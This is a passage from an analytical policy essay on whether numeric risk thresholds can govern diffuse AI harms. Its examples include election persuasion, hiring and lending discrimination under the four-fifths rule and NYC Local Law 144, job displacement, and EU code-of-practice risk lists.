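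Reaching 2.5 million people would also be hard, because most people ignore political messages from strangers, whereas the participants in the experiments had agreed to take part. If only 2% of those who received a message had a full conversation, a campaign would have to contact 125 million people, more than four times the number of voters. A popular chatbot wouldn't have this problem, because people already bring their political questions to it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week. A slight political slant in one of these chatbots could therefore matter more than a highly persuasive model used by a campaign.

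The leading candidate will campaign too, and if they use an equally persuasive model to reach a different 6% of voters, the trailing candidate has to reach about 14% instead of 8%. If instead half of the people who switch change their minds again before election day, the trailing candidate has to reach 17%. A developer can't measure these effects before release because they depend on what parties, journalists and voters do afterwards.

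### Responses that work differently in elections

A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests about weapons, but harmful political persuasion is much harder to identify. A request for a convincing letter about housing policy looks the same whether it comes from a student, a charity or a foreign influence operation. If the model refused all such requests to hinder a few malicious users, it would also deny help to many people with legitimate reasons to take part in politics.

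Restricting access to persuasive models could even increase the risk to elections. Vetting customers means fewer potential attackers have a weapons-related model, but a party with sole access to the most persuasive model gains an advantage it wouldn't have if everyone could use it. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that political contests could come to depend on who has the most powerful AI.

Their experiments suggest a more specific safeguard. A developer could limit the length and speed of a model's replies when it argues for a political position, since these limits removed the model's lead over the coached debaters in the experiment. The model would still be as persuasive as those debaters, though, and could hold thousands of conversations at once. People using a model with published weights could also ignore the limits.

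### What the EU requires of platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, whether their services could harm elections or public debate. They must then take reasonable and proportionate measures against the risks they find. Independent auditors check whether they comply, and the European Commission can fine those that don't up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

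Like a compute threshold, the figure of 45 million determines who has to assess the risk, not how much risk is acceptable. The law sets no maximum number of misled voters or changed votes. It places the duty on companies that can see how many people watched a video, how quickly it spread and which accounts promoted it. These companies can also act while a campaign is under way, which a model's developer often can't once others have built products with the model.

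Romania's 2024 presidential election shows how hard it is to establish cause and effect, even with this information. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate with little support in most polls, won the first round on 24 November with about 23% of the vote. Romanian intelligence agencies alleged that a coordinated campaign on TikTok had promoted him. On 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the election. It cited undeclared funding and the non-transparent use of digital technology and AI, although most of the published evidence concerned TikTok accounts and paid influencers.

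Fewer than 3,000 votes separated the second and third candidates, and second place decided who would face Georgescu. A campaign that persuaded 3% of the people it reached to switch from the second candidate to the third could have reversed their positions by reaching about 46,000 people, or 0.5% of voters. A limit based on the number of people reached would probably have been far too high to catch such a campaign.

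Supporters of the annulment point to the speed of Georgescu's rise and to his claim that he had spent nothing on his campaign. Critics reply that many Romanians were angry with the established parties and may have voted for him anyway. Romania reran the election in May 2025 without Georgescu, and another hard-right candidate won about 41% in the first round before losing the run-off. That result makes it unlikely that TikTok created all the demand for such a candidate, but it doesn't show how many votes the platform changed in November 2024. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, said in early 2025 that courts shouldn't annul an election on the basis of classified intelligence alone.

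Eleven days after the annulment, the European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok over whether the company had properly assessed and reduced the risks to the election. The Commission can investigate this by examining TikTok's records and procedures, without first establishing how many Romanians changed their votes.

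## Bias and discrimination

A numerical threshold looks easier to set for discrimination than for damage to elections, because nobody can count the votes that a chatbot changed. An employer that records applicants' sex and race can calculate what share of each group it selects and compare the shares. The United States has had such a threshold for hiring since 1978.

### The four-fifths rule

Under the four-fifths rule, an employer divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If it selects 60% of the men who apply and 45% of the women, the ratio is 45 ÷ 60 = 0.75. Federal agencies have generally regarded a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that the selection method disadvantages a group, whether or not the employer intended it.

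The rule is a screening guide, not a legal definition of discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, has described it as "merely a rule of thumb" (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025, *Auditing the Audits*). An employer with a low ratio can defend its method under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 by showing that the method is job-related and consistent with business necessity, according to National Law Review's *AI Employment Law*.

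A ratio above 0.8 doesn't prove that an employer is fair. If 50,000 men and 50,000 women apply to a large company, and it selects 60% of the men and 49% of the women, the ratio of the two rates is 0.82 even though 5,500 fewer women are selected. At a small firm, one decision can change the result. If five men and five women apply and the firm picks three men and two women, the ratio is 0.67, but picking one more woman would raise it to 1.

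The federal government is abandoning the guidelines that contain the rule. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII if they allow liability for unequal effects alone. On 16 October the EEOC sent the White House a final rule that would withdraw the interpretive parts of its version, which probably include the guidance on adverse impact. National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* reports that the EEOC planned for the change to take effect in January 2027. Until then, the guidelines remain in place for private employers.

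Title VII still allows claims over unequal effects, and private plaintiffs can bring them without the EEOC's help, according to the law firm Duane Morris in *EEOC Rescinds Its Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance In 2-1 Vote* (2026). Some states are also moving in the opposite direction from the EEOC. Since January 2026, Illinois has treated the use of AI in employment decisions as a civil rights violation if the effect is to discriminate against a protected group, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

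### Why measures of fairness conflict

The four-fifths rule doesn't consider whether the employer's decisions were correct. A bank that uses a model to predict loan defaults can mistakenly refuse someone who would have repaid, or lend to someone who defaults. People might reasonably want each mistake to be equally common in every group, but a model usually can't achieve this while also making its predictions equally reliable for every group.

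Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined this conflict in tools that estimate whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had accused one such tool, COMPAS, of racial bias because its error rates differed between Black and white defendants. Chouldechova showed that a tool can have unequal error rates even if a high-risk rating means the same probability of reoffending in both groups. A later version of *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) expresses the relationship in one equation:

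FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For the bank's model, the symbols mean:

- p, the base rate, is the share of a group who would default.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of the people flagged as likely defaulters who really would default.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of actual defaulters whom the model fails to flag.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who would have repaid but whom the model flags anyway.

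Suppose that 1,000 people apply from each of two groups, with base rates of 50% and 30%. The model has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 for both groups:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 300 |
| Would repay | 500 | 700 |
| Flagged correctly | 350 | 210 |
| Flagged wrongly | 150 | 90 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 13% |

The model's flags are equally reliable in both groups, and it misses the same share of defaulters in each. But if the bank refuses everyone the model flags, it refuses 30% of the good borrowers in group A and only 13% of those in group B. It would also fail a four-fifths test, because it approves 50% of group A and 70% of group B, a ratio of 0.71.

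The bank could lower group A's false positive rate to 13% and keep the PPV at 0.7, but the model would then miss 70% of group A's defaulters instead of 30%. The conflict disappears only if the base rates are equal or the model never flags a good borrower.

In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, a tool with equal PPVs and equal false negative rates would flag Black defendants who did not reoffend about 1.6 times as often as white defendants who did not. The base rates may also be biased. If the police are more likely to catch an offender from one group, that group will appear to reoffend more often than it does, and a tool trained on the records will learn that bias.

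A regulator setting a threshold therefore has to choose which measure to apply it to. The bank's shareholders would probably care most about the PPV, while a good borrower the bank refused would care about the false positive rate. Someone worried about the wealth gap between the groups might prefer the approval ratio. The choice is a value judgement that better data about the model wouldn't settle.

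### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required annual audits of automated tools that help employers screen job applicants or choose people for promotion. An independent auditor must calculate each tool's impact ratios, which compare groups by sex and race much as the four-fifths rule does. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

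Local Law 144 has a measurable proxy and a test but sets no minimum ratio, and the main response to a bad result is to publish it. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, though it might face a claim under Title VII.

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for these audits and found 116, posted by 31 organisations between July 2023 and November 2024. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants, often with some automation.

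The other companies weren't necessarily breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on nothing else, gives the tool more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a person's judgement. An employer whose managers merely consult the scores may not need an audit. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) criticises the law for letting employers decide for themselves whether it covers them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation, which an earlier study by Wright and colleagues called "null compliance".

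Of the 116 audits, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. Wright and colleagues had found that 96% of the ratios in 13 earlier reports were above 0.8, but that percentage counts individual ratios rather than audits. Those reports contained about 30 ratios each, so a small share of low ratios could affect a large share of the reports.

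Missing data make the ratios less reliable. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool selects 48 of the 100 applicants known to belong to one group, and 50% of applicants in the group with the highest selection rate. The ratio is 0.96. If another 50 applicants of unknown race all belonged to the first group and the tool rejected them all, that group's selection rate would fall to 32% and the ratio to 0.64.

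Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits that reported how many applicants had missing data. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That case is unlikely, since it assumes that all the missing applicants belong to whichever group is being examined. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants had the same mix of sex and race as the rest, the figure was 28%.

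Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law allows "test data" if an employer has too few records, and at least one auditor produced scores with a random number generator, which can't be used to measure the tool's bias. Auditors can also pool the records of several employers, so a company may rely on an audit that includes none of its own applicants.

The law also leaves open whether an audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). The choice can change the audit's result. If a tool's ratio is 0.9 and the ratio in the interviews that follow is 0.85, each stage is above 0.8, but the combined ratio is 0.77.

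New York City has enforced its AI hiring law weakly. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The New York State Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations. They also found that 75% of their test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached the department. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and that the department accepted most of the recommendations.

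The department has since become more aggressive under a new commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that it announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists in September 2026 and has warned companies about harmful uses of algorithms. More staff could catch missing or careless audits, but they couldn't use Local Law 144 to ban a tool for having a low ratio.

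The data may also get worse. Local Law 144 takes its categories from the EEO-1, a federal report on the race and sex of a company's workers. According to Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026), the EEOC sent the White House a final rule in November to abolish the report. The EEOC has also proposed ending the federal duty to keep data on how selection methods affect each race and sex. Some state and local duties would remain, but an employer that stops recording this information can't calculate a ratio.

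### What a model's developer doesn't know

The developer of a general-purpose model may not know what its customers use the model for or whom its use affects. One customer may use it to shortlist nurses while another uses it to assess loans or write wedding speeches, and each deals with different people. By contrast, the company that sells a hiring tool knows that the tool ranks applicants, and the employer knows who applied.

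A developer can run a paired test before release, giving the model pairs of CVs that are identical except for the applicant's name and checking whether CVs with names associated with one group get lower scores. In a hypothetical example, the scores in groups X and Y each form a bell curve, and Y's average is lower by a fifth of a standard deviation. This gap is small, and a randomly chosen applicant from Y would still outscore one from X about 44% of the time.

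Whether the gap breaks the four-fifths rule depends on how selective the employer is. If the groups are the same size, the results are:

| Employer's cutoff | Selected from X | Selected from Y | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The median score | 54% | 46% | 0.85 |
| High enough to select 10% of X | 10% | 6.9% | 0.69 |
| High enough to select 1% of X | 1% | 0.58% | 0.58 |

The same model would pass at a warehouse that interviews half its applicants and fail at a law firm that interviews very few. An auditor would report a ratio of 0.85 in both cases, because Local Law 144 uses the median score as the cutoff for tools that give scores. The developer can't calculate the relevant ratio without knowing the cutoff for interviews, which the employer may choose later.

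The employer's instructions could also change the result. A request to check whether applicants have a nursing licence leaves a model little room for bias, while a request to find people who would "fit our culture" leaves it a lot. A developer could test many instructions, but 20 jobs, 10 sets of instructions and 5 cutoffs would make 1,000 combinations. The developer would then have to decide whether to apply the threshold to the average ratio, the worst ratio, or the ratio for the most common use. Almost any model would probably fail if the threshold applied to the worst ratio, partly because some ratios would be low by chance.

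A paired test also misses bias that doesn't depend on names. A model that marks down every applicant with a two-year gap in employment would give identical scores to identical CVs from a man and a woman, but it would reject more women if more of them had taken time off to raise children. Employers can see this in their own results, but the developer needs a realistic set of applicants to see it. The Illinois law addresses a similar problem by banning employers from using ZIP codes as a stand-in for membership of a protected group.

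A model can show bias even when it isn't selecting people, for example by suggesting engineering to boys and nursing to girls who ask for career ideas. Such cases have no selection rates to compare. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) notes that prominent audits of language models' decisions focus on consequential matters such as hiring and child protection, and that laws also target specified uses. Its researchers instead sampled everyday activities and asked which cases of bias people would prioritise, rather than assuming that people would care most about the largest numerical gaps.

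### The Berkeley threshold

Raman and colleagues recommend treating risk as intolerable if a model's bias exceeds "acceptable industry standards for fairness metrics" and causes a substantial disparity in outcomes or effectiveness. They also want regular audits that compare outcomes between groups, to detect discrimination that builds up over time. They suggest a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 typically indicates little disparity.

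The reference to industry standards is the weakest part because, if the standard is whatever leading models achieve, it allows the same risk creep as a moving baseline for uplift. Raman and colleagues suggest an illustrative score from 0 to 1 that combines several measures, including the words that a model associates with different groups. They don't say what score would be too high. Someone would also have to decide how much each measure counts, which is the same value judgement as choosing between the bank's error rates.

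The range from 0.8 to 1.2 is more specific, but the result can depend on which group's rate is divided by the other's. If a model selects 45% of women and 55% of men, the women's rate divided by the men's is 0.82, which is inside the range, but the men's rate divided by the women's is 1.22, which is outside it. A range from 0.8 to 1.25 would avoid this, because 1.25 is 1 ÷ 0.8.

The measured disparity also depends on which outcome the auditor counts. If a bank approves 98% of applicants from one group and 90% from another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.92. But the bank refuses 2% of the first group and 10% of the second, so applicants in the second group are five times as likely to be refused.

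Raman and colleagues rightly insist that the ratio is meaningful only if auditors also check combinations of characteristics. Suppose that 100 people apply from each of these groups:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Total selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 60 | 40 | 100 of 200 |
| White applicants | 40 | 60 | 100 of 200 |
| Total selected | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 200 of 400 |

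The ratio is a perfect 1 by race and by sex separately, but a Black woman's chance of selection is two-thirds of a Black man's or a white woman's.

Checking more combinations makes the groups smaller and the ratios less reliable. If a fair tool selects half of all applicants, a group of 20 will have a ratio below 0.8 about 13% of the time by chance. Local Law 144 lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some false alarms, but audits often report no ratio for Native Hawaiian or American Indian applicants as a result.

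Developers would also struggle to apply the Berkeley threshold before release, although Raman and colleagues write mainly for them. The threshold is a ratio of outcomes, so calculating it requires real decisions, which employers and banks make after release. The ratio would work better as a trigger for investigating a particular use of the model and, if necessary, restricting it.

Raman and colleagues also warn that unequal performance can cause deep resentment and a loss of trust in institutions, depending on how a society has treated the affected group in the past. The same ratio might therefore be tolerable in one country and intolerable in another, which is a problem for a developer that releases one model worldwide.

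### When many employers use the same model

If employers had all the duties and developers had none, a harm that affects the whole job market might go unnoticed. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a qualified applicant 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all ten will reject the same applicant about once in 10 million cases. If they all use the same model and it makes the same mistake for each employer, all ten will reject the applicant in 20% of cases.

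Each employer's error rate is 20% either way, so its impact ratios could also be the same. An audit of one employer would miss the difference. To detect it, someone would have to track applicants across employers and count how many the model rejected at every one. A developer, or a company that supplies many employers, could better help with this than any single employer.

American courts have begun to consider whether a supplier of hiring software can be liable for discrimination. In Mobley v. Workday, a man said he had applied unsuccessfully for more than 150 jobs through the software company Workday, and its AI discriminated against older applicants. In July 2024 the court allowed his claims to proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 it conditionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action. Neither ruling decided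 whether the software had discriminated. Employers can still be liable for decisions they outsource.

The Workday case applies only partly to frontier models. Workday sold a service for hiring, while a general-purpose developer may not know that its customer is an employer. Employers also use different instructions and cutoffs, so the same model won't always reject the same people. But only the developer can fix the model for everyone at once, which seems a good reason to give it some duties even if it can't guarantee a particular ratio.

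A developer could run paired tests for common uses such as hiring and lending, publish the results, and warn customers about uses where the model does badly. Raman and colleagues also want developers to build tests that customers can adapt to their own field. An employer could run the test with its own applicants, instructions and cutoff, and a regulator could set a limit on the result.

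## Why diffuse harms resist thresholds, and what is used instead

Discrimination and damage to elections are diffuse harms, made up of many small or indirect effects across a society with no single event to count. Thresholds work poorly for them because a workable threshold needs six things at once:

- a harm that people can count
- a baseline to compare it with
- a causal path that runs mainly through the model
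- a test that developers can run before release
- broad agreement that the outcome is bad
- someone who can act on the result and so reduce the harm

Weapons, attacks on infrastructure, damage to democracy and discrimination meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Condition | Weapons | Infrastructure | Democracy | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countable harm | Deaths | People cut off and length of outage | Turnout, but trust only roughly | Selection rates, if employers keep records |
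| Baseline | Volunteers with only the internet | Past attacks, though defences keep changing | Nobody can rerun the election without the model | Earlier decisions by people, which may also be biased |
| Causal path through the model | Fairly direct, though attackers also need materials | Fairly direct, though it depends on the target's defences | Mixed up with parties, media and events | Mixed up with employers' instructions and cutoffs |
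| Test before release | Uplift studies | Simulated networks | Persuasion, but not its effect on a vote | Paired tests, but not real outcomes |
| Agreement that the outcome is bad | Nearly complete | Nearly complete | Weak, because campaigns exist to change minds | Strong in principle, weak on which measure to use |
| Someone able to act | The developer | The developer and the utility | Platforms and election officials more than the developer | Employers and banks more than the developer |

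The causal path is often the hardest condition to meet, because many models may contribute to the same diffuse harm. Suppose about half the public trusts elections, trust falls by 5 percentage points over ten years, and 50 AI models caused the whole fall in equal parts. Each model lowered trust by 0.1 points, so all 50 would stay under a limit of one point per model. To detect a fall of 0.1 points with the usual 80% power, researchers would have to survey about 3.9 million people before a model's release and another 3.9 million afterwards, and they would still have to rule out every other cause.

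### Is the difference only one of degree?

Weapons thresholds also rest on vague terms such as "meaningful uplift", so the contrast may be less sharp than it looks in the table. Nobody can estimate the yearly probability of a biological attack well enough to derive a precise limit on uplift from it. Researchers have tested political persuasion on tens of thousands of people, while the laboratory trial of biological uplift had 153 participants. A threshold for misinformation is also easy to write down. Raman and colleagues give the example of a model that helps malicious users increase the reach of misinformation by x% and pushes engagement past y%, though they leave both figures blank.

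The difference between measuring diffuse harms and measuring help to attackers seems to be one of degree, but the difference in what a higher score means is closer to one of kind. If a model gives an attacker more help, the risk goes up, so people who disagree about where to set the threshold can still agree that a higher score is worse. By contrast, a more persuasive model may do more good as well as more harm, and a model that is fairer on one measure may be less fair on another.

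This makes it easier to replace vague words with numbers in a weapons threshold. Raman and colleagues replaced "substantial" with 25 points, and a critic can propose 15 or 40 instead. Nobody could replace "an unwelcome alteration of values" with a number in the same way.

### Do developers leave out inconvenient risks?

A less charitable explanation is that developers leave some harms out because dealing with them would be costly. Andrew Maynard, who studies how organisations handle risk, makes a version of this argument in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a July 2026 preprint from Future of Being Human. He rewrote it from a draft that Anthropic's model Fable 5 wrote under his direction. He compared the safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026.

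Maynard identifies four filters that determine which risks tend to remain in a framework a company writes for itself: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. Risks that are left out become "orphan risks", which the company may still address, but at its own discretion and without published thresholds. He calls the gap between the risks a company selects and the risks regulators select for it the "safety differential".

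Maynard's main example is OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion in 2025 and bring it back a year later in its document for regulators. He sees little evidence that the risk suddenly grew in between, but the law had changed. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own framework two months after the final EU code required signatories to assess it, so regulation may have influenced that decision too.

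Drawing on work by Khlaaf and colleagues, Raman and colleagues warn that specialised thresholds for advanced and sometimes futuristic capabilities can distract from existing hazards. They also cite Raji and colleagues on harms that come from a model's limitations. A capability threshold can't catch these harms because they occur when the model works badly.

The Frontier Model Forum gives four criteria for including a risk, which can serve as a reply:

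- The model adds danger beyond what existing tools allow.
- The harm could be severe and large, such as serious harm to many people or tens of billions of dollars in damage.
- There is a credible path to the harm, even if it is unlikely.
- The harm could happen almost instantly or be irreversible, which leaves little time to react.

The Forum says many developers deal with other risks through their ordinary risk management policies. It also argues that countries generally recognise the extreme risks, whereas culture may shape how people see the rest.

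These criteria explain the omission of discrimination fairly well, since it usually builds up slowly enough for people to notice and correct it. Size is a less convincing reason to omit it. If biased lending cost 10 million people $2,000 each, the total would be $20 billion, which arguably meets the Forum's standard for economic damage. The harm would stay off the list mainly because it was slow, but a slow harm can also be hard to reverse by the time anyone has measured it.

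Being hard to measure is an even weaker reason for leaving a risk out. The Forum reports growing agreement that frameworks should cover autonomous behaviour by AI, although it describes these threats as entirely novel and says there are no established methods for assessing them. If developers can include that risk before they know how to measure it, they could also include other risks that are hard to measure.

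Sexual images of children are a useful test case because they meet most of the six conditions. Raman and colleagues would treat a model as intolerable if it complies with requests for illegal toxic content. A developer can check for this before release, and almost everyone agrees that the outcome is terrible. Yet few developers' frameworks covered such images in early 2025. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to the European Commission published by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), reports that only one of the industry frameworks cited by the drafters of the EU code set out to address human rights and child sexual abuse material in a meaningful way. Developers may well have dealt with such images through filters and usage rules instead, but difficulty of measurement can't explain why they left them out of their frameworks.

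Severity seems to explain more of the pattern than measurability does. Developers have mostly defined severe harm as mass casualties or enormous financial losses, which excludes most diffuse harms even if they can be measured. The published documents don't show whether developers chose this definition on principle or for convenience. Researchers who don't sell models have made similar choices. For example, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* excludes job losses and algorithmic bias from its scope.

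### How the EU's list changed

Official lists of risks have both widened and narrowed. Between November 2024 and February 2025, Raman and colleagues widened their list to include societal harms, citing the second draft of the EU's code of practice as one of the policy developments that persuaded them. The EU's drafters then narrowed their own list.

The first draft of the EU code, from November 2024, listed discrimination as a systemic risk only if it was large-scale, a condition that CDT (2024) considered unnecessary. The second draft required developers to address some risks, such as cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation, but only to consider others, such as privacy infringement, according to Filodiritto's *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*. The third draft, from March 2025, put discrimination in the optional group. It also put threats to democratic processes there, according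 to CAIDP, a policy group that took part in the drafting.

The drafters argued that other laws, including other parts of the AI Act, dealt better with these risks. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) replies that most of the AI Act's duties on fundamental rights apply to finished AI systems, not to the models inside them. A company that builds a hiring system on someone else's model must reduce only the risks it can reasonably reduce through its own design or by providing technical information. If the system is biased because of the underlying model, there may be no one with a duty to fix it.

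A second argument was that a systemic risk must come from "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Older and weaker models also discriminate, so on this reading discrimination isn't specific to frontier models. CDT answers that the AI Act also ties systemic risk to a model's reach, and that one model may underlie a wide range of applications. It also cites research in which larger models were better at processing African American English but more prejudiced against its speakers.

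Supporters of the draft also said it would make compliance easy, because many companies already used similar safety frameworks. This is the weakest of the three arguments. Those frameworks mostly left out discrimination and other harms to rights, so a code modelled on them would make the companies' own choices the official standard.

The final code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, has two lists:

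| | Specified risks | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| What is on the list | CBRN attacks or accidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation | Examples such as risks to non-discrimination, privacy, democratic processes, economic security and the environment, and risks from child sexual abuse material |
| When a developer must analyse the risk in full | Always | Only if the developer identifies it as a systemic risk of its model |
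| How the developer sets the limit | Measurable tiers based on capabilities | Tiers, or other criteria if tiers don't suit the risk |

Developers have to draw on the second list when they compile possible risks, examine the nature and sources of each one, and decide which are systemic. A systemic risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale. Under the first requirement, a developer can exclude discrimination by the same reasoning the drafters used in March.

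If a developer identifies discrimination as a systemic risk, it must develop scenarios, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and justify why the risk is acceptable. It may use something other than capability tiers only for risks on the second list. The drafters seem to have accepted that such tiers don't suit every harm.

Academic lists of systemic risks remain broader than the code's. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), which draws on the research literature, includes discrimination, the erosion of fundamental rights and harm to animals. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that the code's four specified risks are largely traditional AI safety concerns and barely cover fundamental rights outside harmful manipulation.

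### "A substantial number of jobs"

Economic disruption would be at least as hard to turn into a threshold. Raman and colleagues would consider it intolerable if AI systems can displace "a substantial number of jobs" and, without adequate measures such as a basic income, leave large groups of people in poverty with no means to live.

To use this threshold, someone would have to specify the number of jobs, the place and the period. If a country with 100 million jobs loses a million over ten years, the loss is 0.1% a year, which could easily go unnoticed among ordinary changes in employment. If a region with 5 million jobs loses a million within a year, it has lost a fifth of its jobs.

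The threshold would also have to state whether new jobs offset lost ones. If AI eliminates 2 million jobs and creates 1.8 million, the net loss is only 200,000, but the new jobs may not go to the people who lost theirs. A count of lost jobs would miss companies that lay nobody off but stop hiring graduates.

Before release, a developer could test what share of an occupation's work a model can do, but the result wouldn't predict how many jobs will disappear, because that also depends on demand. Suppose a model takes over 60% of the work in an occupation with a million workers. If customers want the same amount of work, employers need 400,000 people. If lower prices lead customers to want two and a half times as much, employers still need all one million.

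Withholding a model also may not save many jobs. If other companies sell models that can do the same work, employers can switch to one of those. People also disagree about whether such job losses are bad, since producing more with fewer workers is one of the main ways countries become richer.

Raman and colleagues partly deal with this by focusing on poverty and measures to prevent it. But governments provide most of those measures. The same model might be tolerable in a country with generous unemployment benefits and intolerable in one without them, and the developer controls neither country's benefits. A government could use the threshold to decide when to spend more on support, which seems more practical than asking a developer to use it to decide whether to release a model.

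### Alternatives to thresholds

Raman and colleagues accept that cumulative harms may call for limits on particular applications rather than a halt to development. The most direct limit is a ban on a use. The EU's AI Act prohibits some practices, including certain kinds of social scoring, in which an organisation rates people on their behaviour or personal traits and treats them worse as a result. A regulator only has to establish that an organisation is doing what the law prohibits, without estimating the total harm from social scoring or testing the model. The ban applies regardless of the model's size or age.

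A ban works only when the harm comes from a use that lawmakers can define, such as an employer scoring workers in a particular way. They can't prohibit a general loss of trust. There seems to be little published evidence on how much the EU's bans have changed what companies do.

Lawmakers can instead place duties on deployers, the organisations that use AI in their own work and can see the results. New York City's hiring law is a discouraging example, with few audits and weak enforcement. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect, so they cannot yet be judged by their results.

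Deployers also need information from the developer. Under the third draft of the EU code, developers had to document how they looked for biases in their data, but they didn't have to share this documentation with the companies that built products on their models. An employer could find that its results were biased but be unable to learn why.

In an impact assessment, an organisation sets out whom a system might harm, how badly, and how it plans to prevent the harm. This doesn't require agreement on a numerical limit, so the method can cover damage to rights and democratic processes as well as deaths. The AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment only from public authorities and some private organisations, which CDT says excludes the vast majority.

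The best evidence on such assessments comes from the reports large platforms must write under the EU's Digital Services Act. An early analysis cited by CDT warned that in the first round, platforms focused on risks created by their users at the expense of risks from the design of their own services, including their algorithms. A company that assesses itself has a reason to look for causes outside its own products.

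Monitoring after release is the alternative that most resembles a threshold. A regulator, the companies involved and the people affected would agree in advance on a few indicators, the level of each that triggers a review, and who must do the review and by when. For a lending model, the indicators might be the ratio of approval rates between groups and the number of successful appeals. For jobs, one might be the rise in unemployment in occupations that use AI heavily, compared with similar occupations that don't. The parties would have to agree that these levels warrant a review, but not that the harm becomes intolerable at exactly those levels.

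A regulator with many indicators would need a way to limit false alarms. If 20 independent indicators each have a 5% chance of passing the trigger by luck in any quarter, at least one will do so in 64% of quarters. Requiring an indicator to pass the trigger two quarters in a row lowers the chance of at least one false alarm over any given pair of quarters to about 5%, but it also delays real alarms by three months.

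The EU code already requires developers to monitor their models after release. Its suggested methods include reporting channels, discussions with affected groups and privacy-preserving analysis of usage records. A serious incident can also oblige a developer to reassess its whole framework. But the monitoring is mainly for systemic risks that the developer has already identified. If a developer decides that discrimination isn't one of them, it has much less of a duty to look for it.

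Support for these methods rests more on expert opinion than on measured results. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts about risks to critical sectors, democratic processes, public safety and fair treatment. The experts rated incident reporting, outside audits and risk assessments before release most highly. Incident reporting and other monitoring after release can detect a harm only once some people have suffered it. Monitoring therefore suits lending better than elections, because a bank can reconsider a refused loan but a country can rarely rerun a vote.

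## What experts agree and disagree on

The most detailed evidence of what experts think about thresholds comes from *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, by Jonas Schuett and colleagues at the OECD, the University of Oxford and the Centre for the Governance of AI. In autumn 2024 they invited 379 people to rate 98 statements from -2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"), and 166 took part. Of the invitees, 268 belonged to an OECD network of AI policy experts and the rest were AI researchers outside it. A separate public consultation drew 45 participants.

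| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify whether a model exceeds a threshold | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence the process of setting thresholds | 1.54 |
| If a model exceeds a risk threshold, the company should examine it further before release | 1.49 |
| Thresholds should keep up with the state of the art | 1.47 |
| Governments should be able to enforce the response | 1.46 |
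| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| Because risk estimates are unreliable, risk thresholds should not be part of a strict rule | 0.00 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | -1.43 |

### Where experts agreed

Participants thought companies might play down a risk to stay below a threshold (1.44, one of the two highest ratings). Outsiders can catch this only if they have enough information. Participants supported both accredited outside assessors (1.28) and self-assessment by companies (0.79), but preferred outside assessors.

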